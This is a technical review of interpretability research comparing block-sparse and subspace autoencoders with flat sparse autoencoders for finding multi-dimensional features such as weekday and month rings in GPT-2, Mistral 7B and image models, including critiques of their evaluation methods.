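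The last condition is stricter for rare features. If a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs and the other inputs are empty, the error it contributes is multiplied by p while the penalty stays the same, so the condition becomes λ < pt²/d. A feature that appears on one token in a thousand would need a λ a thousand times smaller than a feature that is always present, but all blocks share the same λ.

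Dalili and Mahdavi also tested SASA on the planted data with 256 features that they had used for TopK. They set λ to zero and selected four blocks, one for each feature present. A 16-dimensional feature took 1.2 blocks of width 16 on average, or 2.1 blocks of width 8. With 32 active numbers, SASA explained 83.0% of the variance in these features, and TopK explained 47.1%. On one-dimensional features, SASA explained 91.6% and TopK 99.6%. The block counts can miss some splits, because they measure only how many blocks it takes to span 90% of a feature's subspace. Two blocks that each spanned the whole subspace and divided its values between them would count as one, although the theorem is meant to rule out that kind of split.

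Another argument for blocks is that they can need less data, which matters because running Mistral 7B to produce activations takes about 25 times as long as training a SASA on them. Dalili and Mahdavi derive how many samples are enough to estimate a subspace, and the minimum needed for every direction of a fragmented dictionary to receive at least one sample. The second number can be far larger for features with many dimensions, but not for a circle. In GPT-2, with an error of 10% and 95% confidence, their formula for the subspace gives about 530,000 samples. Sixteen directions cover a circle to that precision if coefficients can be negative, and the minimum for those directions is about 86 samples.

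### What absorption measures

The main measure in the language-model experiments is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent already includes its direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, a flat autoencoder found all four. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, just as the word "short" always occurs with a starting S. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. Both solutions reconstruct the input equally well, but two latents with activations of 1 have an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent along the sum has a penalty of 1.41.

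In an autoencoder for Gemma 2, the "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They suggested group penalties as one possible remedy.

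Weekdays can show both absorption, which comes from hierarchies of concepts, and fragmentation, which concerns shapes such as circles. A general weekday latent may not activate on "Tuesday" because a Tuesday latent already includes the weekday direction. A block can represent both the general direction and the differences between days, so it can stay active for every weekday.

Dalili and Mahdavi use the first-letter test from Chanin and colleagues, in a form similar to the one in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. For each letter, a linear probe finds a direction that identifies words starting with that letter, and a second procedure picks the letter's main latents. Mean absorption measures how much of the direction other latents supply when the main ones supply too little of it. Full absorption is the share of words on which all the main latents are inactive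 and another latent supplies at least 40% of the direction. Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals.

### The matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA on GPT-2 with three flat autoencoders (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), which select latents one by one. All had 24,576 decoder directions and an L0 of 120, and trained on 300 million tokens at layer 7. Only SASA used normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, so the match was not perfect. The table gives averages over three runs and shows the best flat autoencoder for each measure.

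| Measure | Best flat autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Full family absorption (lower is better) | 25.0% | 10.9% |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | 68.9% | 86.2% |
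| Automatic interpretability (higher is better) | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. The original activations score 100%, and replacing them with zeros scores 0%. The flat autoencoders scored 99.6% to 99.7%. SASA scored 98.7%, which is three to four times as far from 100%.

SASA's advantage is more consistent on families than on first letters. Tested with three dictionary sizes and three values of L0, it had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine settings, though by only half a point in one. It had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in four. The scoring may explain part of this difference. The first-letter test treats each number in a block as a separate latent, but the family test treats the whole block as one unit so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A block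 of six directions has more ways to supply the family's direction than a single latent does.

Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family also identify the member, for example which weekday a token names. Dalili and Mahdavi chose one block, or up to six flat latents, by how well they detected the family, and fitted a linear classifier to their activations. Raising the limit from six numbers to 24 increased SASA's accuracy from 86.2% to 94.8%, and that of BatchTopK, the best flat autoencoder, from 68.9% to 86.7%. The flat autoencoder evidently spreads much of the same information across more latents. The selection rule also puts it at a disadvantage, because a unit must fire on at least half of the family's examples. If the days were equally common, an autoencoder with seven perfect latents, one for each day, would have no eligible latent for weekdays, because each would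 fire on only a seventh of the examples.

Autoencoders matched on L0 also differ in reconstruction quality. A second set of autoencoders, with 12,288 decoder directions, allows a comparison between versions that reconstruct about equally well.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Cross-entropy score | Mean family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
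| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |

The advantage in family absorption mostly disappears, and the remaining differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The advantage in member prediction remains large in the first pair but nearly disappears in the second. The fairer comparison depends on what we want to hold fixed. With an L0 of 120, SASA activates 20 blocks of six, so a person reading its output has 20 units to interpret, compared with 30 for the Matryoshka autoencoder.

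SASA also did worse on automatic interpretability. In this test, a language model writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new examples will activate the unit. The flat autoencoders scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fit a block well because the block combines several related values. *AbsTopK* (2025), which evaluates latents that can be positive or negative, omits the test because other researchers have questioned its reliability.

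### Months and weekdays in Mistral 7B

The Mistral version has 4,096 blocks of eight and an L0 of 80. Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on 500 million tokens from layer 8 and compared it with the flat autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained on the same layer. SASA lowered mean first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9% and full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%, with slightly better reconstruction. But the flat autoencoder had twice as many decoder directions, an L0 of 285 and an L1 penalty, and was trained on twice as many tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from using blocks.

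The rule that selected 77 flat latents for month names selected only eight blocks. Each block has eight decoder directions, so the eight blocks still contain 64, and much of the reduction comes from counting larger units. The more significant result is that one block contains the whole ring of months, which had to be reassembled from many latents in the flat autoencoder.

To test whether Mistral uses these blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi wrote prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the first mention of the day and measured the total probability the model gave to weekday names as the next token. They did the same for months. For each concept, they used the block whose norm best distinguished its names from other text.

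In the first experiment, they removed everything in the activation that lay in the block's subspace.

| What they removed | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random subspace of eight dimensions | 86.1% | 90.0% |
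| Random vector as large as the part removed | 86.2% | 89.7% |

In the second, they replaced the day or month with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution for the missing kind of name. The probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 34.6%, and to 78.7% when they doubled the addition. For weekday names, it rose from 5.0% to 52.0% and then 80.1%. Vectors of the same size from the other blocks, or in random directions, never raised either probability above 12.0%, even when doubled. Even in sentences written for weekdays, the month vector made month names far more likely than weekday names.

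The controls show that the effect is specific to the selected blocks. But removing a block left the probability at 41% to 45%, far above the roughly 5% with an unrelated noun, so Mistral must also encode information about the name outside that block.

Neither experiment tests whether the model uses position on the ring, because both measure the total probability of all month or weekday names. The result would be the same if the model answered Friday instead of Monday. The added vector is an average over the names. If the names are evenly spaced on a ring, this average lies at the centre and doesn't favour any of them. The vector may work simply as a direction for "month" or "weekday", which one flat latent could also supply. The earlier work on calendar arithmetic is still better evidence that Mistral uses position on the ring, because moving a point around the ring changed the answer.

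### Block width and rank

Wider blocks give each feature more dimensions, but fewer blocks can be active at the same L0. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the block width on GPT-2 with 12,288 decoder directions. These are the results at an L0 of 120, with member prediction based on up to 24 numbers.

| Block width | Active blocks | Cross-entropy score | Mean first-letter absorption | Mean family absorption | Member prediction |
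|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

With blocks of two, family absorption was about as high as in the flat TopK autoencoder of the same size (49.7%). It fell steeply as the blocks widened, while first-letter absorption changed little. Similarly, in the larger dictionary, widening the blocks from two to six lowered family absorption from 43.4% to 23.9%, but first-letter absorption only from 13.9% to 11.3%. However, at an L0 of 240, blocks of eight had more family absorption than blocks of six.

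A ring fits in three dimensions even with an added intensity axis. If the benefit came mainly from keeping such rings whole, it should have levelled off at a block width of about four. The continued fall suggests that wide blocks also capture other differences between members of a family, or simply that larger units score better on this test.

The nuclear-norm penalty is meant to let wide blocks adapt to smaller features. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on planted data with 128 features of one to eight dimensions and 128 blocks of width 10. They defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for those matched to eight-dimensional features. It also reduced explained variance by about one percentage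 point. Because blocks for one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions, a feature's dimension cannot be read from the rank of its block.

### One feature or several?

One GPT-2 block, number 1473, responds to days, months, years and seasons. When Dalili and Mahdavi plotted its activations on ordinary text, the four categories occupied separate regions. The block could represent one large feature for expressions of time, or several features that happen to share it.

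Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature supports the second reading. It separates parts that never occur together, and a token that names a weekday does not normally name a month. Their search of the same GPT-2 layer had also put days, months and years in separate clusters. The case for a single feature is stronger for months and seasons, because both mark a position in the year and the seasons lay among the months on Mistral's ring.

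Dalili and Mahdavi also plot the months of block 1473 in a circle, with the seasons among them, but this is weak evidence. They fitted the projection to put the twelve months as close as possible to their places on a calendar circle. With six numbers per month, such a fit would account for about half the variance even if the months were arranged at random. They placed each season at the average of its months, so the seasons had to fall in the right places.

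The training objective does little to stop features from merging into one block. If two features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the nuclear-norm penalty is the same whether they share a block or have one each. Sharing also frees a block for something else, and when both features are present, they use one of the s places instead of two. The main limits on merging are the block's width and interference from dimensions that the current feature doesn't need.

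Merging also happens on planted data, where the true features are known. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained a closely related autoencoder with blocks of three and found cases where one block represented three separate one-dimensional features. They attribute this to giving all blocks the same width when features differ in dimension.

Other blocks also look more like topics than single features. One GPT-2 block contains separate clusters for sports, championships and awards, and one in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents. Block 1473 also doesn't contain everything GPT-2 represents about time. It took 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance in the model's activations on prompts with terms for dates and times, but the block has only six.

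Applying Engels and colleagues' reducibility scores to the activations inside a block could help decide the matter. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not provide meaningful axes within it, and that they often had to interpret blocks by inspecting them. To find the ring of weekdays in block 1473, researchers would first have to separate the weekdays from the months, years and seasons.

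## Block-sparse featurizers and the splitting that remains

Goodfire thought there were more efficient ways to find manifolds than regrouping latents after training, and was already working on new architectures. In 2026 Fel and colleagues at Goodfire presented three, called block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). Like SASA, the subspace autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi, a BSF switches whole blocks of decoder directions on and off. The two teams worked at about the same time, but Fel and colleagues tested their versions on planted manifolds and image models instead of language models. Another group then repeated the planted-manifold test and found that blocks can also split a feature.

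### Three featurizers

The three versions differ in how they compute each block's numbers and how they choose which blocks stay active.

The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. This design is almost the same as SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty.

In the Grassmannian BSF, the decoder directions within a block must be perpendicular and have length one. The encoder uses the same directions, multiplied by a single learned number. The constraint on the decoder rules out duplicate directions within a block, the first problem Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann had with the group penalty. It also makes the norm of a block's activations equal to the size of its contribution, so the k blocks that are kept are the ones that would contribute most. The directions gradually become less perpendicular during training, so Fel and colleagues correct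 them every 20 steps.

The Group Lasso BSF learns a separate encoder and a threshold θ for each block. It multiplies the block's numbers z by

max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0)

With a threshold of 0.2, a block with a norm of 1 shrinks to a norm of 0.8 and keeps its direction, while a block with a norm of 0.15 is set to zero. The loss includes the group penalty only when more blocks are active than the researchers want.

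None of the three applies a ReLU, so a block's numbers can be negative, as in SASA. Allowing negative numbers matters more for wider blocks, because with a ReLU, a block of perpendicular directions could reach a quarter of a plane but less than one part in 65,000 of a 16-dimensional space.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the block's norm nor its contribution, so labeling a single coordinate makes little sense. To find where on the manifold an activation lies, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to the block's contributions and read the position from the leading components.

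They also derive the idea of counting blocks from a statistical model. Each feature is present with probability π, and its value is then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V in its b-dimensional subspace. The activation is the sum of the features present, plus noise of variance σ². If the subspaces are known, the most probable values are those that minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π]

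The penalty for switching on a feature is larger for rarer features, and also for wider blocks if the ball is large, because V grows as the b-th power of the ball's radius. The exact penalty means little, however, since V depends on the units of measurement. A ring also leaves most of its ball empty. Finding the best set of blocks is computationally intractable in general, so each BSF only approximates the best set.

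### Recovery of planted manifolds

For the planted test, Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and each of the rest took one of the seven other shapes that Bhalla and colleagues used, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four features, without noise. The features' subspaces had about 237 dimensions in total, so they had to overlap much more than those in Bhalla and colleagues' data, which had 126.

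Each featurizer was scored by matching every feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measuring the share of the feature's variance that this block reconstructed alone. A flat TopK autoencoder was allowed as many latents as the feature had dimensions. Its latents could have negative activations, so two would have been enough for a circle. The ceiling came from an oracle that knew which subspaces were active and fitted the values by least squares.

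| Featurizer | Mean R² | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE (mixture of autoencoders) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Flat TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA (mixture of factor analysers) | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The BSFs clearly recovered the shapes in a single pass through the encoder, but under favourable conditions. The data followed the model on which BSFs are based, and Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings. For the vanilla BSF, these were 256 blocks of four dimensions with four active, which matches the number of features present. Researchers studying a real network don't know that number. The flat autoencoder's average is also hard to interpret, because an autoencoder that reconstructed all the segments perfectly and none of the curves would score 0.5.

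### Mixtures and sums

SMixAE and MFA also use units with several dimensions, so their lower scores need another explanation.

Francel proposed SMixAE in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models. It divides its encoder's output among small autoencoders called experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few numbers, and the experts with the largest norms contribute to the reconstruction. Before this step, a leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers. SMixAE chooses its experts across a batch of inputs, so an input may get too many or too few. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected a fixed number of experts for each input, which raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85. They report only the combined effect, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

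MFA starts from the assumption that each activation belongs to one region of the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. If region j produced an activation x, then

x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + noise

Here μⱼ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wⱼ span a small subspace around it, and z is the position in that subspace. The model calculates the probability that each region produced x, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities.

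Weighted averaging is the wrong operation for features that occur together. If one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but every weighted average lies on the line segment between them, where the closest point to the sum is (½, ½). An MFA could give each combination of features its own region, but there are more than ten million ways to choose four features from 128.

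Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that the MFA had learned, but for each activation they picked the few that fitted best and solved for all their contributions together, so that the contributions added up. Recovery rose from 0.38 to 0.88, which means the MFA had found useful subspaces. They regard this method as a practical shortcut, because it abandons the assumption that each activation belongs to one region, which the MFA was trained under.

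Language models may not follow the additive model as closely as the planted data did. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a single word such as "in", while others covered a broad topic such as films. In most settings, moving an activation towards the centre of a region steered the model better than SAE latents did. An MFA can therefore be useful despite its low score on planted sums, but Shafran and colleagues found that it often fragments broad concepts, such as emotions, across several neighbouring regions.

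### How wide should a block be?

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, and reconstruction can't settle the best block width because wider blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

- which blocks are active
- the numbers inside those blocks
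- the error that remains
- a share of the cost of transmitting the dictionary itself.

They trained 288 BSFs on DINOv3, an image model from Meta whose activations have 768 dimensions. To choose how accurately the BSFs should reconstruct the activations, they added increasing error to the activations and measured how well simple classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the error reached 20% of the variance, but depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less.

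At 20% error, the Grassmannian BSF produced its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best width fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla BSF did best with one, two or three dimensions, so in some settings blocks gave it no benefit. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the widest blocks but left more error. Description length changed little near the best widths, and Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact width.

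They attribute much of the advantage to needing fewer bits to identify the active units. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three dimensions, a flat autoencoder with the same number of decoder directions and active numbers has 48 active latents out of 24,576, and identifying them takes about 497 bits. But their curves hold the number of units and the number of active units fixed while the block width changes. Identifying the active units therefore takes the same number of bits at every width, so the bits saved along each curve must come from the smaller error. The flat autoencoder in that comparison also has fewer decoder directions and fewer active numbers.

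A block may leave some of its dimensions unused. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and equals the block's width if the variation is spread evenly across all dimensions. On average it levelled off at about three, even for blocks of 16 dimensions, and they conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions. That estimate depends on the measure. Stable rank gives most weight to the strongest axes, whereas effective rank, which is based on entropy, also counts weaker ones. Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 dimensions used about ten by effective rank.

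A block may also contain more than one feature, or only part of one, in which case its rank is not the dimension of a concept. Both possibilities arise in the planted data, and for most concepts in DINOv3 there is no independent description of the shape to compare with a block. Lighting is an exception because researchers can control it. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving virtual sun and searched for blocks that followed the changes in lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on an object and another tracked the shadow, for all twelve objects.

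They also used blocks to steer SDXL, a model that generates images. Setting a pretzel block to different values produced pretzels with different twists, and in a similar experiment they varied the shape and angle of a hat. They show example images but don't measure how blocks compare with single latents, so the advantage over ordinary steering is uncertain.

### The curve manifold in Inception-v1

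The image model Inception-v1 contains a better-known shape. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in its early layers that detect curves, each within a particular range of orientations. Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder to find latents for orientations that the neurons did not cover. Together, the detectors cover the full 360 degrees, with each responding to only part of that range.

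Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block that stayed active at every orientation. They had given it 16 dimensions, far more than the two a flat circle needs, to see how the network used the extra dimensions. As an artificial curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They decomposed this loop into Fourier harmonics, each in its own plane. During a full turn of the curve, the first harmonic goes around once, the second twice and the third three times.

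| | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Contribution of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the block's variance and occupy six dimensions, two per harmonic. Orientation is therefore a one-dimensional manifold in a subspace much larger than a plane. With the variance distributed this way, two nearby orientations are about twice as far apart as they would be on a flat circle of the same overall size. This fits Olah's suspicion about why networks bend manifolds through extra dimensions.

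Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so their presence alone means little. As a control, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced everything else with noise of the same strength, and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost disappeared, so they must come from Inception-v1. They also have smaller shares in the block than in the original response, which suggests that the block did not create them.

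The meaning of the harmonics is less certain. Fel and colleagues describe them as symmetries the model has learned. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees, which would explain why some curve neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees. But a ring of neurons with narrow, evenly spaced responses can produce higher harmonics without special symmetry, and the noise control doesn't rule out this explanation.

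The same network can yield many wedge-shaped latents or one block that covers the whole circle, depending on the featurizer. A large family of curve latents is therefore weak evidence that the network has many separate curve features.

### An independent test on 128 features

Jerpelea and Ananthram wanted a tool for comparing image models. They turned to BSFs after trying, with little success, to regroup the latents of ordinary autoencoders by correlation and by Ising couplings. Their planted data closely followed those of Fel and colleagues, with 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample contained four features.

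They trained a simplified Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active. This should have been an easy setting, since there were two blocks for every feature and each block was wide enough for any of the shapes. For comparison, they trained a flat autoencoder with the same number of parameters and regrouped its latents in two ways, both based on when they fired. The table gives the mean R² for this dataset and for a second one in which some features tended to occur together.

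| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Flat autoencoder, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The matching rule for blocks suggests that each feature was matched to one latent. If so, the raw score exaggerates the difference, because a single direction can account for at most half the variance of a circle, however well the autoencoder works. The regrouped latents are a fairer comparison, and with independent features they came reasonably close to the BSF.

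Correlation between features hurts regrouping because latents of different features then fire together and can end up in one group. Partial correlation lost much less accuracy than ValuePCA, which makes sense because partial correlation, like the Ising model, controls for the other latents. The BSF learns its blocks by reconstructing activations rather than by grouping latents that fire together, which probably explains why its score didn't change.

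The BSF score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. They searched for the best settings and used blocks of four for the vanilla version, while Jerpelea and Ananthram used blocks of three and left out the Grassmannian encoder's learned scale. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, one block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix and torus. The other shapes, including circles, were recovered well in some runs and badly in others. In any given run, a feature either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to reach it even with eight. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so the BSF could represent every shape. The correlated data gave the same pattern.

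The splitting persisted with dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 blocks would have allowed exactly one per feature. Activating more blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. Bhalla and colleagues had seen a similar problem in flat autoencoders, where a budget above the number of manifolds led to redundant latents.

### How two blocks divide one feature

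When a flat autoencoder tiles a circle, each latent covers an arc. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks usually divide a feature by direction instead. Two blocks take nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, and their summed contributions resemble the full shape.

Suppose two blocks split an idealised circle of radius 1, with one representing only the east–west coordinate and the other only the north–south coordinate. If both fire, they reproduce every point but use two of the available places. If only the larger one fires at each point, the pair recovers 82% of the variance on average, with each block contributing 41%. A single block containing both coordinates would recover all of the variance and use one place.

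Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more alike until they overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance, then separated until they were almost perpendicular.

They suggest that both blocks first learn the strongest axes of the feature. Each block then learns only from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces existing differences between the blocks. Once they cover different parts of the feature, removing either one would increase the error, so gradient descent keeps both.

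This account is tentative. Perpendicular halves reconstruct a sample best when they fire together, but the limit of four active blocks discourages that. The pairs fired together more often than chance, though not very often. Jerpelea and Ananthram also removed two standard parts of the training procedure, the auxiliary loss for unselected units and the gradual change in k, and found that neither contributed much to the splitting.

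The result does not contradict Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem that the best solution keeps a feature in one block. The theorem concerns a single feature and requires a penalty on the rank of the blocks, and this BSF had no such penalty. Every feature was kept in one block in at least one run, which suggests that the splitting depends largely on which solution training reaches.

### Tournament Top-K

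To reduce the splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the rule for selecting blocks. Their Tournament Top-K goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest and accepts a block only if it doesn't overlap too much with one already accepted. It stops once it has accepted k blocks.

The rule uses two thresholds for overlap, measured only along the directions that the blocks actually use:

- Above 0.1, the larger block goes through for that sample and records a win. The smaller block may still win on another sample.
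- Above 0.5, the block with more wins permanently beats the other, which can no longer fire alongside it.

The lower threshold keeps two blocks that each represent half of a feature from being active together. Each block then has to reconstruct the feature alone, so it learns the whole feature. Their overlap rises past 0.5, and one block takes over. Two blocks that belong to different features should instead overlap less as training continues. The two cases look alike early in training, so the contests begin only after about 16 epochs.

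On the correlated data, the proportion of manifolds that the BSF recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90, which still leaves a tenth recovered poorly. (The 0.77 in the table above is a mean R², a different measure.) Jerpelea and Ananthram report this improvement only for planted data. In a real network, two related features might overlap and still occur together, so a rule that forbids their blocks from firing together could do harm.

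Splitting does occur in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs with blocks of three on DINOv3 and on CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. They found that most of the features they examined were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect on a feature. They describe these experiments only briefly and without figures, but the results suggest that the single curve block in Inception-v1 may not be typical.

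### Blocks of different widths

Fixed widths also cause the opposite problem, since a three-dimensional block can merge three line segments into one unit. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to remedy this by mixing block widths, using 128 blocks with one dimension, 38 with two and 90 with three. They hoped that each feature would get a block of the right size.

Mixing block sizes didn't work under any of the four selection rules. When blocks were selected by their plain norms, the three-dimensional blocks won too often because their norms sum over more numbers. Most of the segments ended up in these wide blocks, and recovery of the curved features collapsed.

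They then divided each norm by the square root of the block's width, which favoured the one-dimensional blocks too much. The geometry suggests why. For a value of strength 1 inside a three-dimensional feature, the correct block scores 1/√3, or 0.58. A one-dimensional block that points within 55 degrees of the value scores higher, so several one-dimensional blocks can outscore the block that contains the whole feature. Subtracting a fixed amount for each dimension failed in a similar way, and so did a JumpReLU version with a penalty on the number of active units.

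Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the mixed dictionary would have a lower loss than the ordinary BSF if every feature were in the right kind of block. Training could not reach that solution, because the loss would have to rise before a feature that settled in the wrong block early on could move to the right kind. Engels ran into the same problem when he shuffled the groups of a trained autoencoder.

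Merging also appeared in block crosscoders, used here to compare two models. These have one shared set of latent values and a separate decoder for each model. A block can use some of its dimensions for a feature found only in the first model and the rest for an unrelated feature found only in the second. A latent in an ordinary crosscoder has a single value, so the two features could share it only if they always rose and fell together. Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer on planted data.

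### Quadratic latents

Another way to cover a circle with one unit is to change what a latent measures. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents whose activation depends on products of the input's coordinates. For the plane spanned by perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, such a latent can compute

z = (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)²

On a circle centred at the origin, z is the same at every point, so one latent can respond equally to all seven days. A latent built from one squared direction would fall to zero at two points on the circle. Dooms and colleagues call a latent that combines several squared directions a composite. The combinations are learned during training, so composites can differ in dimension, which Jerpelea and Ananthram could not achieve with mixed blocks.

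The quantity z is also the squared norm of a Grassmannian block with the same two directions, apart from the learned scale. The block passes both coordinates to the decoder, while the quadratic latent passes only z, which is enough to detect the feature but not to distinguish Monday from Thursday. To see the feature's shape, Dooms and colleagues project the original activations onto the latent's directions.

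Their autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the products of all pairs of coordinates of the activation x, instead of x itself. These products are the same for x and −x. If an activation contained only a ring of months centred at the origin, January and July would lie on opposite sides and be indistinguishable. In a real activation, products with other components can help tell them apart.

Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders on every second layer of a Qwen 3.5 language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Composite latents reconstructed the activations better than latents with a single squared direction. Latents with no limit on the number of directions did better still, but they usually spread over many dimensions and were harder to interpret. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composites well. One composite responded to particular years, and another to the word "drug", with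 examples spread between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar. Bhalla and colleagues had likewise found that flat autoencoders match one another more closely on a manifold than on its pieces. Dooms and colleagues have not yet altered the latents to see how the language model responds, so there is no direct evidence that it uses the shapes they found.
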